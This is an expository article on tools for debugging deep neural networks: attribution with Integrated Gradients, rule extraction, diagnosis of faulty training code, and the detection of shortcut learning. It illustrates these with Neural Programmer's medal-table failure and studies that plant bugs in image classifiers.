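# Debugging tools for deep neural networks: attribution, rule extraction and dataset diagnosis

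## What debugging a trained network means

Debugging a deep neural network means finding out why it gives wrong or unreliable answers and changing it so that it no longer does. The tools software engineers use to debug ordinary programs work poorly on networks, because nobody writes the procedure a network follows. Instead, a training program adjusts numbers, often millions of them, until the network's outputs match a set of examples, and those numbers determine the procedure. Researchers have therefore built other tools. Attribution scores the parts of an input by how much they contributed to an output, rule extraction produces explicit rules that imitate the network, and dataset diagnosis looks for faults in the data used to train or test the network.

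Neural Programmer, a network that answers questions about tables, can reach a right answer by a faulty method. Given a medal table and the question "which nation earned the most gold medals", it names the right nation. *Challenges in Modern Machine Learning*, a University of Chicago dissertation (Mudrakarta, 2019), examines the steps behind this answer. Neural Programmer answers by chaining four operations from a fixed list of fifteen. The list includes max, which finds the row with the largest value, but for this question the network used reset, prev, first and print. Reset selects every row, prev in effect drops the last one, first keeps the top row of the remainder, and print reports the nation in it. No step compares medal counts. The answer was right because the table listed nations in descending order of gold medals and the winner was not in the last row. If the rows were shuffled,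 the network would probably give a different answer to the same question.

A failure mode is a describable class of inputs on which a trained network behaves wrongly, or behaves correctly for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. In this example, the shortcut is row order, and the failure mode consists of all questions about a largest value that the network answers by position, including the ones it gets right.

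### How a network learns, and why its test score misses the problem

A network is a graph of simple arithmetic operations, usually arranged in layers. It takes in arrays of numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or lists of numbers that stand for words. Each operation transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result on, and the final operations produce the output, often a probability for each possible answer. Many of the operations multiply their input by weights, which are numbers that stay fixed after training. The intermediate results are called activations, and they differ from one input to the next.

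Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the right answers. The gradient then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone went up slightly. In the simplest form of training, the program moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ,

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. It does this over and over. (A gradient can equally measure how an output responds to the input rather than to the weights, and several attribution methods start from there.)

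This loop doesn't check how the network reaches a right answer. Each of Neural Programmer's training examples consisted of a question, a table and an answer, but didn't specify which operations should produce that answer. If the question is who won the most gold medals and the table is sorted by golds, a network that picks the top row scores exactly as well as one that compares the values in the gold column.

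To check the result, developers usually split their data at random into a training set, which is used in the loop above, and a test set, which is not. The share of test questions that the network answers correctly is its test accuracy. This is a good check against memorisation, since a network that has only stored its training examples will do badly on new ones. It is nearly useless against shortcuts, because a random split gives the test set the same regularities as the training set. If the medal tables in the training set run from most gold to least, those in the test set do too.

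In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on the toy task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All of these rules would pass a test set made in the same way, so you can't use it to tell which one the network learned. The network had learned position, and when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape, although a person would say it was obviously the intended rule.

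The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from features such as a metal token visible on the scan. Hospitals differ in how common pneumonia is among their patients, so identifying the hospital was enough for a reasonably good score, even though the network had learned little about pneumonia.

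Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) point out in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* that a high test score is evidence of a good network only if the test set represents the real task, which is hard to check by hand in a large dataset. They could check part of this for Neural Programmer because Pasupat and Liang had already produced altered versions of the tables. The network scored 33.5% on the original held-out questions, which was the state of the art among systems that learned from answers alone. It scored 23% on the altered tables, so close to a third of its original score depended on how the tables happened to be laid out.

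### The five steps of debugging, and what is missing

A developer debugging an ordinary program notices a symptom, locates the part of the program it comes from, works out the cause, repairs it, and tests again. Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, defines model debugging more briefly as detecting and fixing a model's errors. Most of the difficulty is in the steps between detecting and fixing, when the developer has to locate the source of an error and work out its cause.

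*Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), a statement from a laboratory that builds such tools, contrasts a conventional program, which fails at a particular line where a debugger can stop and display the state, with a network, where the cause of a failure is spread across the weights. The network runs much the same arithmetic whether its answer is right or wrong, and no branch executes only when the answer is wrong.

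A network also lacks modules with fixed meanings. In a well-written program, a function called "sort" sorts, and a developer can check whether it is causing a bug. A single unit of a network usually has no such defined job. In Mudrakarta's example of a network that classifies animals, no individual unit corresponds to an ear or an eye. Instead, sets of units carry meaning together, which is called distributed representation. Neural Programmer is an exception at its last stage, where the chosen operations have names that a person can read. If the network had produced its answer directly, the medal shortcut would have been much harder to see.

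Debugging also requires knowing what the output should have been. The requirement for a sorting routine can be stated in a sentence. For a task like answering questions about tables, developers have thousands of examples with answers, but usually no general statement of what makes an answer correct. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people turn to learning from examples.

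The five steps are hard to apply to the medal question from the start, because the answer was correct and there was no symptom to notice. Someone has to look for the failure, either by inspecting how the network reached its answer or by changing the input in a way that ought not to matter. The last steps are also difficult. Repair often means changing the data and training again, and because training involves chance, two runs of the same program can produce different networks. A better score after a repair may therefore be partly due to chance. Passing the old test set doesn't show that the repair worked either, because the network could pass it by using the shortcut.

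### Faults in the training program are a different problem

Much of the research on "debugging neural networks" is about bugs in the code that builds and trains them, not about debugging the trained network itself. For example, a developer might choose a loss function that doesn't suit the task, leave out a layer, or set the learning rate too high. These mistakes usually make the network train badly, and a tool can check for signs of this.

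One such tool, DeepDiagnosis (Wardat, Cruz and colleagues, 2021), records weights, activations, gradients and loss during training and checks them for eight kinds of symptom, such as gradients that shrink almost to zero, units that output only zeros, or a loss that stops falling. When it finds one, a decision tree of 24 rules maps the symptom and its location to one of seven kinds of advice. In one case from the programming forum Stack Overflow, the final layer of a developer's network for a two-class problem produced a single score, which then went through softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. Softmax always turns a single score into exactly one, so the network's output could not distinguish the classes. DeepDiagnosis took 35 seconds to report an error in the weight updates and recommend changing the softmax function.

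On 53 programs with known bugs, it recognised that 46 were faulty, found the right location in 34 and gave the right advice in 28. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) argues that engineers need tools that help them understand and repair a problem as well as identify it. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared several such tools on a common benchmark. The best specialised tool found on average 31% of the faults listed for each program, or 61% when equally effective alternative fixes also counted. GPT-4, a general language model given only the faulty program and a prompt, reached 91%, though people had to translate its free-text answers into fault types by hand.

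Debugging tools can also learn shortcuts. Some of these tools are classifiers trained on records of past training runs. In *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, Jahan (2026) trained a simple one to tell four types of fault apart, using runs from 38 programs with deliberately inserted bugs. Its accuracy, averaged over the four types, was 0.469 when runs from the same programs appeared in both training and test data, but 0.279 when the test programs were new. Guessing would give 0.25. Further checks traced the gap to features that identify the program rather than the fault. Splitting the runs at random had hidden this, as it does in the stars and moons example. *Deep4ge* (2026), a larger collection of 14,227 recorded runs covering seven categories of fault, should allow a broader test of such tools.

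None of this helps with the medal question. If DeepDiagnosis detects no symptom by the end of training, it reports that the model has no issue, and a network that has found a good shortcut trains normally. Wardat and colleagues encountered a related problem in two of their test programs, where the validation data, used to check the network during training, probably overlapped with the training data. Accuracy looked high, and the tool reported no problem. Attribution, rule extraction and dataset diagnosis are meant to find failures of this second kind, in networks that trained normally and score well.

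### Where a bug can enter

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort bugs by their source. They count as a bug any contamination of the learning or prediction process that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that lead to errors. The definition is usefully wide, since it takes in a harmful association before it has caused a single wrong answer. Their three classes follow the path from data to prediction:

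- Data contamination is a defect in the training inputs or their labels. If every bird in the training pictures appears against a blue sky, the network can learn to associate sky with "bird".
- Model contamination is a defect in the network's own parameters. A coding error might, for instance, accidentally reset some of the weights to their untrained values.
- Test-time contamination is a defect in the input at the moment of use. The pictures may have gone through different preprocessing from the training pictures, so that the network receives numbers on a scale it never met in training.

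The classes of bug matter because a tool that exposes one well may be useless for another. Adebayo and colleagues went on to test this.

The medal failure fits the first class only imperfectly. The tables were accurate, whereas "contamination" suggests errors that someone could remove. People do list medal winners from the top down, just as cows do mostly stand on grass, and a realistic dataset would reflect these patterns. The data failed to rule out a bad way of answering, and whether that counts as a defect depends on what the network is for.

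### Three problems left open in 2019

Mudrakarta's dissertation closed its chapter on network analysis with three problems that it had run into and not solved.

The first is how to help a developer abstract a network, or reduce it to an outline that a person can reason about. Before any analysis of Neural Programmer could begin, someone had to work out which inputs affect which outputs. The input passes through several stages of preprocessing, and the analysis needed a stage where a person could still interpret the numbers and gradients could be computed. It also needed the right output to explain, and the operations the network selected turned out to be more informative than its final answer. The result was a Python sketch of about 35 lines that left large parts of the network as black boxes. Mudrakarta calls the work painstaking and asks how a tool could help with it.

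The second concerns the routes that information takes inside a network. In a conventional program, an if-statement sends execution down one branch or another, and a debugger can examine each branch separately. A network mostly has no such branches. Numbers flow along all the paths at once, and a single path may carry no meaning. Mudrakarta proposed that groups of paths might be meaningful. One such group, picked out by hand from knowledge of how Neural Programmer was built, seemed to match question words to column names. How to find meaningful groups in other networks without such knowledge and some guesswork remained an open question.

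The third is how to state what correct behaviour is when the task comes in ordinary language. A test set specifies the right answers only for the questions it contains. Mudrakarta suggested building a grammar, a set of explicit rules for interpreting questions, and adding rules extracted from the network until the grammar simulates the network's choices closely enough. Developers could then read and check the rules. But a grammar that imitated Neural Programmer faithfully would also answer the medal question with the top row, and someone would still have to judge that answer wrong on grounds independent of the network.

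## Attributing a prediction to its inputs, shown on a question-answering network

In the medal example, attribution scores each word of the question to explain why Neural Programmer chose *first* when the question called for *max*. Mudrakarta and colleagues computed such scores with Integrated Gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), and then used them to write questions that the network would get wrong.

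### From the gradient to Integrated Gradients

The obvious score for an input is the gradient, taken with respect to that input instead of the weights. Developers who debug a linear model often multiply each coefficient by the value of its input, and multiplying gradient by input is the nearest equivalent for a network. It fails wherever the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues show this on a network with a single input,

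F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU, a very common operation in networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, F rises with it from 0 to 1, and beyond that it stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, so x gets no credit for the output. Yet x is the only input there is, and moving it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. A confident prediction is often in this position, with a probability so close to one that small changes in the input hardly move it.

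Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, an uninformative reference input such as a black image or an empty question, and collects the gradients all the way from there to the actual input. Call the baseline x′ and the input x. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from one to the other, and the score of the i-th part of the input is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

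The attribution for one part of the input is the distance from its baseline value to its actual value, times the average gradient along the path. In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the moving point is 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals F(2) − F(0).

The match with F(2) − F(0) is no accident. As the point moves, F changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all parts of the input, of the gradient times the distance for that part. Adding up these changes over the whole path gives the total change in F, so

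IG₁(x) + … + IGₙ(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

Because of this property, called completeness, the scores are in the same units as F. If F is a probability, a score of 0.3 means that this part of the input contributed 0.3 to the change in probability from the baseline, and a negative score means that it lowered the probability.

A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly for a real network, so it averages the gradient at evenly spaced points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, although a machine translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The developer can check whether there are enough points by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output, since completeness requires the two to be equal. In the one-input example, 20 points give an attribution of 0.9 and 300 points give 0.993, if the gradient at the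 corner counts as zero.

### The baseline, and why anyone should trust the formula

Every score is relative to the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this to how people assign blame, which involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. They recommend a baseline that contains no signal and on which the network's output is close to zero. Near-zero output alone isn't enough, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that a network gives "elephant" a score of zero, and attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the microscope. For text, they replaced each word with a vector of zeros. This corresponds to no real word, but they found that it worked well, and their explanation is that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

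It is harder to say why this formula should be the right one. A natural test is to remove the parts with the highest scores and see whether the output drops. But a picture with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the output might drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no test they could think of separated three possible culprits, namely the altered data, a badly behaved network and a badly behaved attribution method. So they argued from properties, or axioms, that any reasonable method should have. Besides completeness, these include:

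- Sensitivity: if the input differs from the baseline in one part only, and the outputs differ, that part gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this in the example above.
- Dummy: a part that the output doesn't depend on gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently their insides work.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores.
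- Symmetry: two parts that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind with these properties, but others found counterexamples to the claim as stated. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, recount these counterexamples and prove uniqueness for the same formula from different sets of axioms.

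The axioms still leave room for disagreement about how to divide credit among the inputs. Take a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first number, because the first number is always the smaller one along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, switches the numbers from baseline to input one at a time and averages each number's effect on the output over both orders, which gives each number ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective. It is therefore safer for a developer to treat the scores as hints about where to look than as measurements of a quantity in the network.

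Attributions have been fairly useful as hints. In a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given protein, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms of one molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the network's design, which made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically. In another network, which predicted the type of answer a question required, the name "charles" turned out to trigger the prediction "yes or no".

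Researchers still use Integrated Gradients on much larger networks. In *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer language and vision-language models, it gave the most reliable scores of the gradient methods tried. It may no longer be the best method available. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that a newer method was more faithful than Integrated Gradients to the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the datasets tested.

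### What Neural Programmer computes

Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016), in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*, trained the network on about 10,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time, turns the question into numbers. Then, in each of four steps, a selector produces two lists of probabilities, one over the fifteen operations and one over the columns of the table. During training, the network blends all the operations in proportion to their probabilities, so its answer changes smoothly with its weights and the gradient exists. Once trained, it takes the most probable operation and column at each step.

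A single network of this kind answered 34.2% of the test questions correctly, while a conventional system that relied on hand-written grammar rules reached 37.1%. The network and all the accuracies in this case study are now dated, but the procedure for finding the faults is much less so. The usual approach today is to write the table out as text and put it in the prompt of a large language model, as Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Power of Order*.

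Mudrakarta sketched the network by hand before computing any attributions. This work resembled program slicing, which traces a wrong value back to the statements that could have influenced it. In the first phase of the sketch, the network chooses operations and columns. In the second, ordinary code with no learned parts applies them to the table.

The first phase receives only four things:

- the words of the question;
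- the names of the columns;
- a table-match input, which marks the cells that share a word with the question;
- a column-match input, which does the same for column names.

The network receives the rest of the table only in the second phase. When it chose between first and max for the medal question, it had no access to the medal counts, so it could not check that the rows ran from most gold to least.

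The sketch also made clear what to explain. The second phase is a series of discrete steps without useful gradients, so the targets became the eight choices made in the first phase, an operation and a column at each of four steps. Mudrakarta decided to examine the influence of the table first, and then that of the question with the table held fixed. These decisions had to be made before applying Integrated Gradients, which requires a function, an input and a baseline.

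### The programs it runs on an empty question

The baseline for this analysis was an empty question, with both match inputs set to zero and the column names left in place. With this input, the network gave some operations much higher probabilities than others, and the favored operations differed from table to table. Mudrakarta had expected it to spread its probabilities evenly, since there was nothing to answer. A table's default program is the sequence of operations the network selects for that table when the question is empty.

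The default was reset, reset, max, print on 109 tables and reset, prev, max, print on 68. With the column names blanked out, the network still leaned towards reset, prev, max, print, giving the four operations probabilities of 0.41, 0.37, 0.50 and 0.97.

After the network was run on an empty question, attribution helped explain the result by scoring how much each column name contributed to the default. For the 68 tables whose default starts with reset and prev, the names that most often scored highest included "rank", "total", "gold", "silver", "bronze" and "nation". People then recognised the list as a description of medal tables. Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest why the network might have learned to use prev there. Medal tables often end with a row of totals, which would be picked in any search for the largest value, so dropping the last row is sensible. But the network chooses its operations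 from the column names and not from the entries, so it also drops the last row when a medal table has no totals and that row is a nation's. This is where the prev in the medal question came from.

On average, 36.9% of the operations the network selected matched the table's default, and for about 6% of the validation questions the whole program matched. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since nearly all the default programs end in print, which is also the right last step for any question whose answer is an entry in the table. The more questionable cases are questions made up of words outside the network's vocabulary, for which it used the default program. Mudrakarta speculates that this helps the network's score, because a guess suited to the type of table is better than none.

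### Which words trigger which operations

Since attributions explain the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline, they have nothing to say about an operation that the default program would have used anyway. On the medal table, the default was reset, prev, max, print, and the real question changed only the third operation, from max to first. The scores for that choice, as Mudrakarta and colleagues report them, were:

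| Part of the input | Contribution to choosing first |
|---|---|
| which | −0.21 |
| nation | −0.42 |
| earned | −0.28 |
| the | −0.09 |
| most | −0.62 |
| gold | 0.98 |
| medals | −0.23 |
| marker word for a column match | −0.10 |
| table-match input | 0.00 |
| column-match input | 1.96 |
| Sum | 0.99 |

The scores sum to the change in the probability of "first", as completeness requires. That probability rose by 0.99, from almost 0 on the empty question to almost 1 on the real one. A single score can exceed 1 because negative scores offset it.

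The word "most" should decide this choice, and it did count against *first*, but too weakly to prevent it. "Gold" counted in favor of *first*, although it is a poor reason to take the top row. Mudrakarta and colleagues single out "gold" as the trigger, but the column-match input has twice its score. That input records that words in the question also occur as column names, so "gold" probably affects the choice in two ways, as a word and as a column match.

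The same heat map shows that, on the empty question, the network would have used max on the column of total medals. Given the real question, it correctly switched to the gold column but also replaced max with first, which ignores columns. If it had kept max, it would have compared the gold medals, as the question asks.

Another question, "what ethnicity is at the top", drew attention to a different kind of fault. Here the network chose prev where the default was next, and "at" contributed 0.36 to that choice, nearly as much as the 0.45 from "top". A preposition has no business selecting rows. Deleting it changed the operation and made the answer wrong. (Mudrakarta and colleagues give the operation triggered by "at" as next in their text. In the dissertation's heat map, next is the default and prev the operation chosen.)

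To see whether such cases were typical, they collected the words that most often scored highest for each operation over the whole validation set. Many were reasonable: "before", "previous" and "above" for prev, "least" for min, "largest" for max. Others made no sense, such as "many" for prev, "not" and "same" for next, and "the" for min. A program can compile these lists, but it takes someone who knows English to see that "many" has nothing to do with the row above. Mudrakarta and colleagues build on exactly this: people are experts at questions and can tell which words should matter. (The same lists can serve as raw material for explicit rules, and some of the odd triggers disappear when attribution follows only one route through the network. Both are subjects of their own.)

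### Checking the scores against the network

A plausible list of trigger words proves little if the scores don't reflect how the network works. Mudrakarta tested the scores by deleting words and running the network again on the same table. For each operation that differed from the default, the test removed the three items with the highest scores. Three seemed right because a trigger can be a phrase, such as "how many". The operation changed in 82.9% of cases at the second step, 98.3% at the third and 98.9% at the fourth.

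The first step needed different treatment because more than 95% of the non-default operations there were *select*, and so many different words could trigger *select* that no three stood out. Removing enough words to account for 98% of total attribution changed the operation in 76.3% of cases.

The opposite test removed the words that contributed less than 10% of the total attribution. This left 93.5%, 92.4%, 87.6% and 95.7% of the programs unchanged at steps one to four, respectively.

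These are good numbers, but the first set would be more convincing with a control in which three words were deleted at random. The medal question has seven words, and deleting any three might well change what the network does. The test with low-scoring words partly makes up for the missing control, because it shows that deleting words often does no harm. Another problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised against all such tests, is that a question with missing words is not a normal question. The more persuasive evidence came from using the scores to predict which complete, readable questions the network would fail on.

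### Tests built from the scores

A network is overstable if it gives the same answer after an edit that changes what the question means. Mudrakarta and colleagues measured this by ranking words by how often they had the highest score in a question. They then deleted all words except the highest-ranked ones from the validation questions and recorded the accuracy as they let more words back in. Neural Programmer kept more than half of its original accuracy with only five words left: "many", "number", "after", "total" and the marker word for a table match. The column-match input also stayed in place.

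The same test was run on a visual question answering network, which takes a picture and a question and picks one of 3,000 common answers. The network normally answered 61.1% of the questions correctly. It kept 44.3% of that accuracy when the questions were completely empty, and more than half when every word except "color" was deleted. The word "color" therefore added only a little, and the result mostly shows how often the network can answer correctly by guessing from the picture.

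Other edits to the questions make the fault easier to see. The network correctly answered "very" when asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building". The scores showed that it relied on only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", so Mudrakarta and colleagues rewrote the others. The network still answered "very" when they asked how spherical the bricks were, and how fast the bricks were speaking. In a larger test, they took questions the network had answered correctly and replaced the subject with an unrelated noun that usually got a low score, such as "tweet" or "childhood". On average over ten such nouns, 75.6% of the answers stayed the same.

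The trigger lists also led to a more aggressive test. If "not" and "same" can trigger the wrong operation, then adding a phrase that contains them should break the answer, even if the phrase adds nothing to the meaning. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote four such phrases by hand and checked that they were free of content. For comparison, they added two phrases whose words had low scores. Neural Programmer's accuracy, 33.5% without any added phrase, changed as follows.

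| Phrase | Placed after the question | Placed before it |
|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| in not many words | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| if its all the same | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| one way or another | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| do you know (neutral) | 29.5% | 31.2% |
| please answer (neutral) | 30.7% | 32.3% |

Together, the four trigger phrases reduced accuracy to 3.3%, presumably counting a question as correct only if the network answered it correctly with every phrase. The neutral phrases together reduced it to 27.1%, but there were only two of them, which gave the network fewer chances to fail. A fairer comparison uses only two trigger phrases, "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same", which together reduced accuracy to 5.6%. The remaining gap of 21.5 percentage points is hard to explain unless the scores had identified words that strongly influence the network's answers.

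Mudrakarta and colleagues did the same for the visual network, with three prefixes chosen by attribution and three neutral ones. "In not a lot of words", "in not many words" and "what is the answer to" each lowered accuracy from 61.1% to between 31% and 36%, and together they lowered it to 19%. The neutral prefixes, "tell me", "answer this" and "answer this for me", together lowered it to 46.9%. About a third of the drop therefore came from adding any words at all, and the rest from choosing them by attribution.

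Deleting words such as "at", "the" and "of" did less harm, lowering Neural Programmer's accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. But this test is the most realistic, because people often leave such words out of search queries and would type "top ethnicity" instead of a full sentence.

Mudrakarta and colleagues also tested whether attributions could predict the success of attacks that others had designed, using a third network that answered questions about a paragraph of text. Jia and Liang had shown that adding an irrelevant sentence to the paragraph often fools such networks, but their method couldn't predict which sentences would work. Mudrakarta and colleagues expected an attack to fail if the added sentence lacked a word from the question that had a high attribution score. One question asked whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV. "Super" had a low score, so an added sentence about "Champ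 Bowl XXV" fooled the network.

Of 1,000 attacks, 508 succeeded. When the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective, 63% of attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest. The scores help predict which attacks will fool the network, but they are far from reliable for any single attack.

### Shuffling the rows, then and now

The idea for the test that exposed the medal failure came less from the word scores than from the program. The heat map showed a question containing "most" leading to "first", and a person who knows what both words mean can see that this works only if the table is sorted. Attribution raised a suspicion about one question, and the drop from 33.5% to 23% on Pasupat and Liang's altered tables showed that the problem was widespread.

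Mudrakarta ran the same tests on the strongest network for this task at the time and found the same problem. That network had learned from whole programs instead of answers, and its training data had already been cleared of many programs that were right by accident. Its accuracy fell by 5.2% on altered tables, 5.7% when the minor words were missing and 24.5% with added phrases.

Large language models still fail in this way. *MMTU* (2025), a benchmark of tasks on tables, includes a test that shuffles a table's rows or columns without changing its meaning. Performance fell consistently, and more for columns than for rows. Dong and colleagues found that random shuffling is sometimes enough to lower the performance of current models, then searched for the worst possible order. A table with eight rows of data and eight columns has about 1.6 billion arrangements, which is too many to try. Their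 program treats the order as something that can vary smoothly, uses gradients to make the right answer as improbable as possible, and then rounds the result to a real ordering. The orders it found lowered the performance of a wide range of models, and those found for one family of models often worked on others.

That search uses the gradient to find the input that breaks the network, which people did by hand in 2018. Someone still had to decide that row order shouldn't matter, and for which questions. Dong and colleagues removed the roughly 1% of questions that depend on row order, such as those about the content of the first row.

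## Where input attribution misses failures

Developers can use attribution to confirm a failure they already suspect, or to discover one that nobody suspects. Confirmation is easier. A developer who thinks that a network relies on the metal token in an X-ray instead of the lungs can pick scans that show the token and check whether it gets a high score. To discover a failure, the developer has to look through the scores for ordinary inputs and notice that something is wrong without knowing what to look for.

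Mudrakarta and colleagues found some of Neural Programmer's faults this way, such as the influence of the word "at", but they had only a few words per question to examine. An image has thousands of pixels, and it is often unclear which of them should matter.

To measure how well attribution does at either task, researchers need failures whose cause they know. They create these planted failures by training a fault into a network, then check whether a tool reveals it.

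### Four planted bugs

Adebayo and colleagues planted four bugs (two in the training data, one in the weights and one at test time) and tested 15 attribution methods on them. These methods included the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. They all produce heatmaps, in which the brightness of each pixel shows its attribution score.

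To test a misleading background, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then told empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the background. An ideal heatmap would put all the weight there. They compared the real heatmaps with this ideal using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. Someone looking at most of these heatmaps could therefore see the problem.

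Mislabelled examples were much harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then compared the heatmap of a mislabelled picture with one for the same picture from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This is not very surprising, since a dog is in the same part of the picture whether its label is "dog" or "bird".

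To simulate damaged weights, Adebayo and colleagues took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. Several methods, including guided backpropagation, produced nearly the same heatmap even after the higher layers had become random. Those layers turn the features the network has detected into a decision, so a heatmap that doesn't change when they do can't explain the decision. These methods change how the gradient travels back through the network and add up only positive contributions. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof by Sixt and colleagues that, over many layers, this calculation converges towards a single pattern regardless of the values passed down from the top layers.

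In the test-time bug, a network was given pictures of a kind it had never trained on, such as clothing for a network trained on handwritten digits. For Integrated Gradients, the resulting heatmaps had a similarity of 0.69 to those from a network trained on clothing, but the correlation between the two pixel rankings was about zero. Two heatmaps can therefore look alike even when their rankings of which pixels matter most are unrelated.

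Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs, the network's predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal network and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both networks. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the faulty network highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway.

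Participants rejected the networks with the other three bugs more firmly, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and the heatmaps played little part. Adebayo and colleagues caution that dog breeds may be a special case, because people can often check the answer themselves. Still, a developer hardly needs attribution when the predictions are visibly wrong. Attribution would be most useful for networks that make correct predictions for bad reasons, but participants were least sure what to do with those networks.

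### When nobody knows what to look for

In the bird and dog experiment, every test picture contained the misleading background. Someone searching for an unknown shortcut may not have such pictures, or may not know to examine them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog pictures. They planted three shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on all the scans of children before puberty. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to other pictures changed the prediction to the matching class more than 85% of the time.

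Attribution did fairly well when the scans showed a tag. On hand X-rays, the four methods tested produced heatmaps with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal heatmap that put all the weight on the tag. The methods did poorly with blur, even when the experimenters knew where to look.

The methods also raised false alarms. When a healthy network received scans with the tag, the heatmaps still highlighted it, and their similarity to the ideal ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across the three tasks. So a bright tag in a heatmap doesn't prove that the network uses the tag.

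For unknown shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues used scans without the tag and compared heatmaps from networks that relied on the tag with heatmaps from healthy networks. Similar heatmaps would not alert a developer to the shortcut. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak by the study's own rule of thumb. These lower values don't support the study's conclusion very well, because they show that the heatmaps did differ. But a developer normally has no healthy network for comparison, and would have to recognise from one network's heatmaps that something was wrong.

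The stronger evidence comes from a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Some of them learned beforehand that the network might be using shortcuts, and others didn't. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user names, and a method that ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The median recommendations, again on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

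| What participants saw | Healthy network, not warned | Healthy network, warned | Shortcut network, not warned | Shortcut network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no tool led people to clearly reject the faulty network. Heatmaps lowered the median rating from 4 in the control group to 3, which is neutral, but a developer who feels neutral about a faulty network will probably still release it. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it, and TCAV can only test for a shortcut that the user names.

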